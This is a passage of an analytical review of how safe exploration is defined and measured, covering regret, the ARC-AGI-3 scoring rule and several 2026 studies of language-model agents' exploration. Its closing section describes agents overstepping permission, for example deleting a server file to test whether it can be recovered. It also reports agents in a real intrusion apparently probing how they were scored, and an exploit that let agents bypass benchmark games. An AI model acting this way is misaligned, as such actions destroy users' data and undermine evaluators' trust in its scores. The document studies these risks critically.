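These results bear on a dispute about how researchers should define safe exploration. In a forum post, *Exploring safe exploration*, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. An agent trained to earn reward in each episode already has a reason to explore within it. Designers have to encourage exploration across episodes separately, and it may lower the reward in the current episode, as when a company crashes a real car to collect data. Hubinger would define safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes.

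Jesse Clifton replied that the extra concept may be unnecessary. An evaluator can treat the whole sequence of episodes as one decision problem and measure regret over all of it. If the loss from a catastrophe outweighs everything else combined, an algorithm can have low regret only by being safe while still learning something useful for later episodes. On this view, researchers in safe exploration have the same goal as everyone else who studies learning, and only the size of the possible losses differs.

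This is largely right about scores. Suppose a catastrophe loses the agent a million points and its expected regret is 1,000. Its chance of causing the catastrophe can then be at most 0.1 per cent, unless it gains extra points by taking the risk. The argument fails if the reward omits the harm, as with the broken tool in the first section, or if the comparator starts from the agent's own state, so that a catastrophe no longer adds to regret once it has happened.

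The regret bounds that theorists usually prove do not rule out catastrophic mistakes. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes* points out that regret in standard models is often proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose an algorithm's regret over $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times this gap. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret over 10,000 steps is at most 100. If the worst outcome is instead a loss of a million points, the bound rises to about 100 million, which leaves room for a hundred catastrophes. The algorithm still counts as low-regret because its average regret per step approaches zero in the long run.

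Heaven or Hell poses a harder problem for Clifton's proposal, since no unaided algorithm can achieve low regret there. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. In Heaven or Hell, such a prior would have to contain almost everything the agent needs to know. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure which action leads to Heaven has an expected regret of 1 over 1,000 steps, but 1,000 over a million. Average regret stays at 0.001 per step forever unless the agent is certain or can learn more before it chooses. Researchers designing low-regret algorithms must therefore also decide where the agent's knowledge of the dangers will come from, which Clifton's definition does not specify.

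Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what can happen when theorists set a different goal. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. If $h_{<t}$ is the agent's history before step $t$, the condition is that

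$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. The best achievable value $V^*$ depends on the agent's history, so an agent in a trap meets the condition perfectly.

To be optimal in every environment, the agent must keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. If one of those things has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of survival is at most 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated". They acknowledge that this word doesn't suit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they think a person or an autopilot unable to do so would have lost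 much of its normal ability.

The proof assumes that no agent can get nearly maximal reward forever in the environment, which rules out the Heaven of the earlier problem. An agent that knew it was in Heaven could stop exploring.

The theorem is consistent with Clifton's criterion, which would reject an agent that destroys itself because it has very high regret compared with a policy that starts at the same point and stays out of danger. The theorem does undermine the practice of judging agents by how well they eventually do from wherever they end up. Evaluators do the same thing when they let an agent make any number of mistakes in training and then test it from a fresh start.

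Hubinger's distinction still has some use under Clifton's definition. In a comment on his post, Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, expects episode boundaries to disappear eventually, since people learn without them. Hubinger largely agrees but wants to track which exploration the training process rewards. An agent pursuing its own goal will explore when this helps it reach that goal, but it has no such reason to gather evidence that its designers wanted a different one. Regret measured by the designers' reward would include the resulting losses, but evaluators couldn't tell from it that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

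Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to let the mentor take over, though this probability falls to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Plaut and colleagues object that any reward guarantees in earlier work of this kind are only relative to the agent's past errors.

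*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, a forum post by a co-author of the paper, draws the blunter conclusion that exploration isn't safe, so an agent should leave it to a trusted mentor, human or otherwise. That moves the danger to the mentor, and regret measured against the mentor doesn't count the mentor's own mistakes. If the mentor has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret and the same 50 per cent chance. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that without an almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better not to use the agent at all.

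## ARC-AGI-3: a benchmark that charges for every action

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of short video games without instructions, in March 2026. Unlike the agents in the previous section, the player has no mentor to ask before taking a risk and has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. Actions beyond the number a typical human needs lower the score, whether they are careful tests or blind guesses.

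### Games without instructions

According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The grid changes only when the player acts. An AI model learns from a short prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it isn't told what winning involves. In one public game, ls20, the player has to transform a symbol to match another object, then carry it across a map to that object.

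ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games: 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 for testing commercial models, and 55 for a competition. The public games have between six and ten levels. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

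### The score

The score is called *Relative Human Action Efficiency*. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores 0. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that completes the first five of six levels gets at most 15/21, or 71 per cent. The final score is the average over all games.

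Published formulas differ on whether the cap applies before or after squaring. The formula in the foundation's paper applies it before, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the text beside it gives a maximum of 115 per cent. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio and then caps the level score at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describe the official scoring program the same way. *OPINE-World* (2026) also checked 1,296 level scores from published scorecards and found caps of 1.00 under the old rules and 1.15 under the new ones. The cap therefore applies after squaring, and an agent reaches it by using about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline.

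Only turns in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time, or run its own simulation of the game, without lowering its score. This favours agents that think before they test something.

Because of the level weights, early tests also lower the score less than late ones. Suppose a game has six levels, with a baseline of 10 actions on the first and 20 on the last. Ten extra actions lower the game score by 3.6 percentage points on the first level and by 15.9 on the last. If the agent learns a rule from the early tests that reduces its actions on the last level from 25 to 20, it gains 10.3 points, nearly three times what it lost by testing.

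### The human comparator

The baseline comes from people who were also playing for the first time, so it includes the actions they took while exploring. An agent that explores as much as they did and then plays as well scores 100 per cent. The comparator is therefore a learner rather than an oracle that already knows the rules.

About ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize counts the actions taken by each person who completed it and uses the median as the human baseline, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. Any one person may not have matched the baseline on every level, and it leaves out people who got stuck. The claim that humans can solve all the games means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42 per cent) ended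 in a complete solution, so a typical person would score well below 100 per cent.

The original baseline, used until April 2026, was harder to match because it was the second-best player's result on each level. Critics objected that this did not represent an ordinary human. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the designers left out the best player to exclude freak results while still setting a competent standard.

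ARC Prize later found that this baseline could reward luck. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. Suppose players who happen to choose correctly need 10 actions and the rest need 15. An unlucky but sensible player then scores 44 per cent against a baseline of 10, but 100 per cent against a baseline of 15. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median. It also raised the cap from 1.00 to 1.15 so that good play on most levels could make up for one poor level.

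The new baseline also has weaknesses. Participants earned five dollars for each game they solved and nothing for saving actions, so some of their moves may have been careless. Some also found a level's solution and then restarted the level to complete it more efficiently. If restarting reset the action count, the baseline omits part of their exploration.

These details matter because the baseline multiplies the score, whereas changing the comparator for cumulative regret normally only adds a constant. A higher baseline raises all uncapped scores on a level by the same factor, so the ranking on that level stays the same but the level has more influence on the average. *Workspace Optimization* found that baselines rose by an average of 15.8 per cent in the fifteen games that ARC Prize revised in April, though part of the rise may reflect changes to the games themselves. A rise that large increases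 an uncapped score by 34 per cent even if the agent plays exactly as before.

### Probe or gamble

Suppose the last level of a game has a baseline of 20 actions. A careful agent makes ten extra tests and then solves the level, taking 30 actions. Its level score is $(20/30)^2$, or 44 per cent. Another agent skips the tests and acts on its first guess about the rules. Half the time it solves the level in 20 actions, and otherwise it never does. Its average score is 50 per cent, so it ranks above the careful agent even though it fails half the time.

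If failure is final, this gamble is attractive only on the last level, because failing earlier also loses the score from every later level. But failure usually isn't final. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that an agent can restart the current level at any time, and that the restart counts as one action. Suppose a wrong guess uses 20 actions, and the agent then restarts and solves the level in 20 more. The level takes 20 actions if the first guess is right and 41 if it is wrong.

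| Strategy on a level with a baseline of 20 | Average actions | Average score | Score without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then solve in 30 | 30 | 44% | 67% |
| Gamble, no second chance | – | 50% | 50% |
| Gamble, restart if wrong | 30.5 | 62% | 74% |

The gambler that restarts takes slightly more actions on average than the careful agent, but scores 18 points higher. If each action lowered the reward by one point, cumulative reward and regret would both rank the careful agent higher. The ranking changes because ARC-AGI-3 converts each action count into a score before averaging, and the score falls steeply just past the baseline, then levels off. With a baseline of 20, the 21st action lowers the level score by 9 points, while the 61st lowers it by less than half a point. A lucky guess that saves ten actions therefore raises the score by more than an unlucky guess that wastes eleven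 lowers it.

Squared regret, which Mussi and Metelli's framework allows, has the opposite effect. The careful agent uses 10 more actions than the baseline, so its squared regret is 100. The gambler either matches the baseline or exceeds it by 21 actions, so its squared regret averages 220.5.

The designers square the ratio to penalize brute force. Without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a human would still get half the credit, which they consider too generous. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives an example of the problem from the 2025 preview competition, where the winning agent completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions, and in one game clicked nearly 350 times without any result before learning what it could click.

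Critics object that squaring hides how much an agent completed. An agent that finishes every level with ten times the human number of actions would score 1 per cent, less than an agent that matches humans on the first level of each six-level game and gets no further. In official tests, the first agent would not finish, because ARC Prize stops a run that reaches five times the human baseline on a level. The designers say this limit hardly affects scores. It has little effect on the score for that level, where the agent would have earned less than 4 per cent, but it also prevents the agent from playing later levels.

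The gambler that can restart ranks first even without squaring. If failure is final, the gamble raises the expected score when its chance of success exceeds 44 per cent with squaring, or 67 per cent without it. To avoid rewarding gambles, an evaluator could average each agent's action counts over several runs before calculating the ratio, and report failures separately.

### Do fewer actions mean less danger?

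The designers argue that counting actions also accounts for risk, because an agent that takes fewer actions is less exposed to hazards. This holds if all actions are about equally dangerous. An agent that wanders a maze for 300 steps will probably meet more enemies than one that crosses it in 20.

It does not hold when an agent takes the extra actions to reduce the danger. Suppose a wrong guess by the gambler ends in a game over. The gambler then loses half of its first attempts and the careful agent loses none, yet the gambler scores higher. A loss affects the gambler's score only through the 21 extra actions it needs to recover.

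Some games have an undo action, which lets an agent try a move, see what happens and take it back. Each test uses two actions but leaves the game as it was, so the careful agent's ten extra actions could be five such tests. Undo protects an agent from getting stuck, but it can't take back a fatal move, because according to ARC Prize the only valid action after a game over is to restart.

Losing a level harms nobody, so ARC Prize has no pressing reason to count game overs. Anyone using these games to judge how cautious an agent is would need to count game overs separately, as Safety Gym does with unsafe steps.

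### From 0.50 per cent to 99.9

At launch, no leading model reached 1 per cent. In the April version of the foundation's paper, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has the highest score, 0.50 per cent. An agent would score about the same by completing only the first level of one game in ten, at human efficiency. The Decoder reported scores under the original rules, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37 per cent and Opus 4.6 at 0.25 per cent. Scores this close to zero are weak evidence of which model explores better.

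By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had come close to the maximum score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported two main results for the 55 games it uses to test commercial models, each with a different *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets Astra keep only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's own reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

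The two results also used different amounts of reasoning. When both used the maximum setting, with the same games and scoring rule, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the harness alone made a difference of about 36 points. The most likely explanation is memory, since a model that forgets what it has learned must either test it again or act on a mistaken belief. An agent may therefore score low on this benchmark because it forgot its discoveries, not because it was too cautious.

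With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. When an agent is this efficient, the score largely stops penalising exploration. If Astra solves a level in 10 actions and the baseline is 20, it could take eight more actions to explore and still get the maximum level score of 1.15. If every level were like this, it could take ten more on each and still score 100 per cent overall. *VISTA* reports total actions alongside the official score because agents with the same score may differ in efficiency.

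The designers had expected that AI agents able to complete the games would still need many more exploratory actions than people. ARC Prize now says this is still true of brute-force methods, but that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as humans once they understand it. It also notes that the games, unlike much of the real world, are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

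Part of Astra's advantage may come from the fact that the score doesn't count reasoning. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra built simulations of the games, searched them for solutions and checked its predictions against what happened. Trying a move in such a simulation is exploration that the score doesn't count. Reasoning does cost money, however, and the Standard run at maximum reasoning cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

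Agents that run on limited hardware are still far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 per cent on the hidden competition games for an open-weight model running on a single graphics card, with nine hours for all the games. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21 per cent. An early version of Banwait's system restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without completing one, so restarting easily is of little use to an agent that doesn't learn from its failed attempts.

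Banwait argues that many wasted actions come from poor perception. On the first level of ls20, where the human baseline is about 10 actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 without success when it received the grid as a table of numbers. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24. The exact figures mean little because this was a single trial. In general, though, evaluators can't tell from the total number of actions which were useful tests, which were errors of perception and which belonged to the final plan, so they need separate measurements to judge whether an agent explored well.

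### Can an agent pass without exploring?

The score also rewards exploration only if the games require it. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) claims that all 25 public games can be passed without intelligent exploration. In Liew's tests, one blind action was enough to pass ten games, and five needed one more action after an initial test. Repeating a single action passed nine, and varied exploration passed the last. Liew also found a software fault that let the agent bypass 18 games by sending a click without coordinates.

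These claims need caution because a software fault explains the results better than easy games do. Every public game has at least six levels, so nobody could finish one with a single ordinary move. The designers' checks included a million steps of random play, which was not supposed to solve any level after the first. Liew's random agent, with up to 200 actions per game, solved none of the five games it tried. In one game that Liew's main agent solved, the software logged an error just before each win, and Liew could not confirm why the agent had won.

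Liew's scores are also unofficial. Each solved game contributes 1.32 because Liew applies the cap before squaring, although a game score cannot exceed 1. Liew also reports 30 per cent for a related competition entry, but the entry's 0.30 was probably 0.30 per cent, given that the milestone winner scored 1.21 per cent.

A weaker version of the criticism is sound. Agents can sometimes win first levels by luck. The designers calculate that random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. Such a win adds little to the score, because the first of six levels is worth less than 5 per cent of the game. High scores on the public games are also weak evidence of exploration, because developers can study those games in advance. ARC Prize showed this with a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human moves, and it leaves public-game results off its official leaderboard.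 Banwait lists several self-reported public scores of 99.9 per cent or more. Liew also regards the private games as the only real test.

Liew varied how many exploratory actions a small language model could make before planning. The model solved two of five games when allowed one action, one game when allowed three, and two games when allowed five. Liew suggests an exploration budget of about 40 per cent of the human baseline but describes it as a rule of thumb from a small test. With only five games, and at least one win that may have come from a software fault, the results can't show whether extra exploratory actions helped.

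## Language-model agents: measuring exploration apart from task success

A language-model agent reads a text description of its surroundings and replies with a command, such as "open drawer 1". Its general knowledge often lets it succeed at a task without exploring, so its success rate is a poor measure of how well it explores. Counting its actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, doesn't separate useful tests from mistakes. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure exploration more directly, by what an agent finds, what it can report afterwards, or how much it loses by settling on an option too early.

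### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents into three text-based simulations without giving them a task. ALFWorld consists of household rooms, ScienceWorld is a house and yard with laboratory equipment, and TextCraft is a crafting game with hidden recipes. Each agent had up to 100 steps to find out as much as it could. Its score was its *checkpoint coverage*. If an environment has $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \ldots, c_M$, then

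$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\text{the agent found } c_i]$$

A checkpoint is a place, an object or a possible action. A program extracts the list of checkpoints from the simulation's internal data and checks it against the text of the agent's run, so nobody has to judge the result. An object counts once it appears in the response to an interaction or examination, and an action counts once the agent has carried it out successfully.

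Ye and colleagues tested whether the exploration was useful by having each explorer write a summary of what it had learned. They gave each summary to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in that environment. Without a summary, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 30.9 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, 5.2 per cent in ScienceWorld and 34.1 per cent in TextCraft.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Average change in task success (points) |
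|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 more than tripled the success rate in ScienceWorld, to 16.9 per cent. Training on tasks reduced the average coverage of both Qwen models. In one bedroom, a task-trained model typed "done" as its first command, then wrote a generic description of a household. This resembles the loss of exploration that Norman and Clune found, but the cause may be simpler, because a model trained only on assigned tasks has never had to act without one.

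### When exploring first made things worse

Notes from the five open models lowered task success in all three environments. Most of the drops were small. ALFWorld has 274 test tasks, so a drop of 2.2 points is about six tasks. The fifteen drops are weaker evidence than fifteen independent results would be, because they all use the same three baseline scores. If a baseline score happened to be slightly high, every explorer compared with it would look worse.

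Of these five explorers, the two with the highest coverage, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, lowered task success the most. One possible reason is that each explorer wrote its own notes, so a model that explored well but summarised badly would look like a poor explorer.

With only ten steps to explore in ALFWorld, even explorers that Ye and colleagues had trained for exploration wrote notes that lowered the other model's success. Incomplete notes can mislead. For example, a list of what is in two of the four drawers might keep the other model searching in the wrong place.

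Ye and colleagues then trained models partly on coverage, with one exploration run for every five task runs. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 77.2 per cent after this training, compared with 73.9 per cent after training on tasks alone. Letting the model explore before attempting the task raised the average to 79.5 per cent after the mixed training, but lowered it to 73.5 per cent after task-only training. After training with five exploration runs for every task run, however, exploring first cut the success rate in ALFWorld from 79.5 to 73.2 per cent.

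These success rates do not count the steps an agent spends exploring. In one kitchen, an agent with good notes cooled a mug and put it on the coffee machine in seven steps, while an agent with poor notes failed after 100. If preparing good notes takes 50 steps, that is a lot for a single seven-step task but little if the notes help with twenty tasks in the same kitchen.

### Asking agents what they know

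Coverage measures what an agent encountered, but not what it understood or remembered. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding and memory with a method called Task2Quiz. An agent first attempts a set of tasks in a text game, then answers questions about the game world. An algorithm chooses the tasks so that an agent completing all of them would visit every reachable room and come into contact with every object it can use.

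The benchmark has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The questions ask where objects are, which rooms connect, which direction one room lies from another, which key fits a lock, and whether something is locked or open. The two scores are

$$\text{task success} = \frac{\text{tasks completed}}{\text{tasks set}} \qquad\qquad \text{quiz score} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions asked}}$$

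| Model, without an added memory system | Task success | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks got the highest quiz score. Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks and understanding the environment are different abilities. They may be right, but the marking rule probably explains part of this result. The correct response is that the question cannot be answered if the agent never saw the evidence, for example because it never entered the room. An agent that never moved and gave this response every time would score close to 100 per cent.

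Liu and colleagues' breakdown shows that models often gained credit this way on questions about directions and connections. Qwen3-32B did especially well on connections, with 69.9 per cent against 51.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. Qwen3-32B may have had more unanswerable questions because it completed fewer tasks and so saw less of each world.

The rule is fair if the evaluator wants to test memory without penalising an agent for what it never saw. But it also means that a lack of exploration alone cannot lower the quiz score. Liu and colleagues nevertheless blame insufficient exploration for the models' low scores on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 got only 35.9 per cent of these questions right. If it never tried to open a box, it could still have got the point by saying it didn't know, so its errors must also involve guessing, forgetting or misunderstanding. An evaluator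 could separate poor exploration from these other problems by reporting how many questions each agent had seen enough to answer, and its accuracy on those questions alone.

### Combining exploration with reward

Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, study agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Buying a good product there may require turning to the next page of results or going back to compare alternatives. These moves make up about 0.1 per cent of the human demonstrations used to train agents, and these agents rarely explore. Guan and colleagues trained an agent called SAFARI to explore more, and proposed a measure of how efficiently it explores.

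The measure counts two kinds of items. *Exposed* items are those the agent has seen, such as products in a list of search results. *Focused* items are those it has examined, such as products whose pages it has opened. Let $N_e(c)$ and $N_f(c)$ be the numbers of exposed and focused items in category $c$, and let $N_e^0(c)$ and $N_f^0(c)$ be the averages for a reference group of agents with only basic training. The surpluses are

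$$x_e(c) = \max\left(0, \frac{N_e(c)}{N_e^0(c)} - 1\right) \qquad\qquad x_f(c) = \max\left(0, \frac{N_f(c)}{N_f^0(c)} - 1\right)$$

Averaging these over categories gives $X_e$ for breadth and $X_f$ for depth. With $R$ as the final task reward, between 0 and 1, the amount of exploration $P$ and its efficiency are

$$P = 1 - e^{-(X_e + X_f)} \qquad\qquad \text{Eff} = P(2R - 1)$$

The exponential stops an agent from raising its score indefinitely by looking at more items. The second formula is "effective" exploration, $RP$, minus "wasted" exploration, $(1-R)P$.

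Suppose the reference agents see ten products and open one page on average, while another agent sees twenty products and opens three pages. Then $X_e = 1$, $X_f = 2$ and $P = 0.95$. With this same exploration, the agent's efficiency is 0.95 if it buys the ideal product, 0 if its purchase earns a reward of 0.5, and −0.95 if the reward is 0.

Exploring therefore lowers this score whenever the final reward is below 0.5, even if the agent would have earned less without exploring. This effect appears in Guan and colleagues' comparison of SAFARI with IPR, an earlier method whose agent hardly explores.

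| WebShop tasks | Reward, IPR | Reward, SAFARI | Efficiency, IPR | Efficiency, SAFARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

SAFARI earned almost twice as much reward on hard tasks but had the lower efficiency, while on easy tasks it earned less reward but had the higher efficiency. An evaluator who used efficiency to find out where exploring helps would get the wrong answer in both cases. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can inflate a successful run's score whether or not exploration contributed to the success.

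The pattern in the rewards is also hard to interpret because Guan and colleagues sorted the tasks by how well IPR did on them. No agent could beat IPR on tasks where IPR scored 1, and an agent only as good as IPR overall would probably beat it on tasks where it did badly. Over all 198 tasks, SAFARI's advantage was only 0.02, and it took 5.4 steps per task instead of about 4.

### Regret in choosing whom to consult

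Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, measure regret in agents that consult other models. In their simplest test, an agent passes each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Peer A answers correctly 60 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent. Before each choice, the agent sees both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored.

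Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times each with GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B. All three models tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they picked the worse peer. UCB, the bandit rule that adds a bonus for options with few trials, usually favoured peer A but kept checking peer B.

Average regret can hide this behaviour. Always choosing B gives an expected regret of $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, and always choosing A gives none. An agent that commits to either peer with equal probability therefore has an average regret of 2.5. An agent that alternates between the peers throughout also has a regret of 2.5, although it never stops exploring. Only the individual runs show the difference, because the first agent has an expected regret of either 0 or 5 in each run, while the second always has 2.5.

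Another test, using peers with success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, examined why Qwen2.5-7B chose badly. With an ordinary prompt, the model was mostly choosing the worse peer by the end of 50 per cent of runs. That share fell to 23.3 per cent when the prompt included the UCB formula and to zero when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. Cumulative regret fell from 20.0 to 13.5 and then 9.9, close to the 9.8 of UCB acting alone. The maximum regret over 50 rounds would be 10, so these figures must come from longer runs or use a different unit. The model could follow the UCB scores when given them but could not reliably work them out from the formula.

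Choi and colleagues also tested groups in which each of ten agents had one passage of text and only two passages were relevant to the question. Compared with random choice, regret was higher when the agents chose whom to consult and lower when a UCB-style algorithm chose for them. In a group answering difficult science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

In these group tests, regret compares the peer the agent consulted in each round with the best peer it could have consulted. Because peers revise their answers as they talk, a bad choice early on could leave every peer worse informed later. The comparison starts from the situation the agent has already reached, so it doesn't count that loss, just as it wouldn't count the loss of an agent already in Hell in the Heaven or Hell problem.

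Earlier research tested single language models on ordinary bandit problems. According to Choi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and others found that the models explored too little, and later work found that explicit algorithms helped. Researchers have since moved from bandit problems to tests that involve other agents or real experimental data, and some models have improved. In Choi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 explored somewhat more than GPT-4 but still often settled too early. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, and its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether it would compare unreliable peers well.

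### Stated and actual exploration

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, so evaluators might hope to measure exploration by reading it. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials science. In one task, a model looks for the best of 1,728 recipes for a chemical reaction. It proposes five experiments in each of ten rounds, and a table of measured results supplies the outcomes.

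The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning. A separate language model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore, and Akke and colleagues compared these ratings with the experiments the models then proposed. The ratings did not correlate with the experiments' novelty or rarity, and had only a weak positive correlation with how much the experiments added to the coverage of possible recipes. They adjusted for the round because exploring is easier and more common early on.

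Akke and colleagues think the models do try to explore, rather than misreporting their plans, but can't identify informative experiments because they stick too closely to the results already in the prompt. In support of this interpretation, the correlations became positive when the models could use a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty, and became stronger when the researchers also removed past results from the prompt. Telling the models to explore changed none of the measures.

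The weak correlations are unlikely to be due to unreliable ratings alone. Nearly all the passages mentioned exploration, which gives some reason to doubt the ratings, but the same rating method produced positive correlations for models with the tool. An evaluator therefore shouldn't take an agent's plan to explore as evidence that it explored.

More novelty is not necessarily better, either. Akke and colleagues measure novelty by the number of components that differ between a new recipe and earlier ones. Each recipe in the 1,728-recipe task has five components: a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. A recipe drawn at random differs from any given recipe in 3.75 of them on average, so random choice scores well on novelty. Removing past results from the prompt made the models explore more but had mixed effects on their performance.

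### Can an agent raise its coverage by clicking aimlessly?

An obvious objection to coverage is that an agent can try commands at random until it has found most of the checkpoints. Suppose a house contains 20 facts, each of which is both a checkpoint and a quiz question. Afterwards, the agent attempts a task worth 1 point. Four agents behave as follows:

- The clicker finds 18 facts at random, remembers nine of them, recognises that it can't answer the other two questions, and fails the task.
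- The idler finds nothing, says so in the quiz, and fails the task.
- The guesser happens to go straight to the right cupboard and completes the task. It finds and remembers three facts, and guesses wrongly in the rest of the quiz.
- The investigator finds and remembers 12 facts, admits that it doesn't know the other eight, and completes the task.

| Agent | Coverage | Quiz score under Liu and colleagues' rule | Facts found and remembered | Regret |
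|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicker | 90% | 55% | 45% | 1 |
| Idler | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Guesser | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Investigator | 60% | 100% | 60% | 0 |

The clicker has the highest coverage. The quiz score doesn't distinguish the investigator from the idler, and regret doesn't distinguish the investigator from the guesser. The investigator ranks first by the share of all facts that an agent both found and remembered. An evaluator can calculate this share just by adding a quiz to the coverage test and giving no credit for saying that a question can't be answered.

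A limit on steps makes aimless clicking less effective. In Ye and colleagues' ScienceWorld tests, LLaMA3.1-8B used 97.5 steps on average and covered 33.7 per cent of the checkpoints, while Claude Opus 4.5 used 97.8 steps and covered 89.3 per cent. A fixed list of checkpoints also avoids the noisy television problem, because random pictures add nothing to the list. Giving an agent's notes to another model should reveal if its discoveries are useless.

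The objection remains strong in small environments, where random commands soon reach almost everything. In large ones, the harder problem is listing what an agent might usefully discover. Ye and colleagues could extract their list from the simulations, but nobody has a complete one for a company's computer network. They also acknowledge that many real environments are too large to explore fully before starting a task.

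### Exploration that exceeds its permission

A more serious objection is that gathering information can do harm. Ye and colleagues prompt agents not to assume how an action behaves, but to "execute it and observe the actual result", and to note which actions are irreversible. This is harmless in a simulated kitchen, but on a company's server, an agent following the same instructions might delete a file to find out whether it could get it back. Doing so would raise its coverage score, because an action counts only if the agent carries it out. An agent that read the manual and left the file alone would get no credit for knowing what the command does.

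METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents in a real intrusion seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

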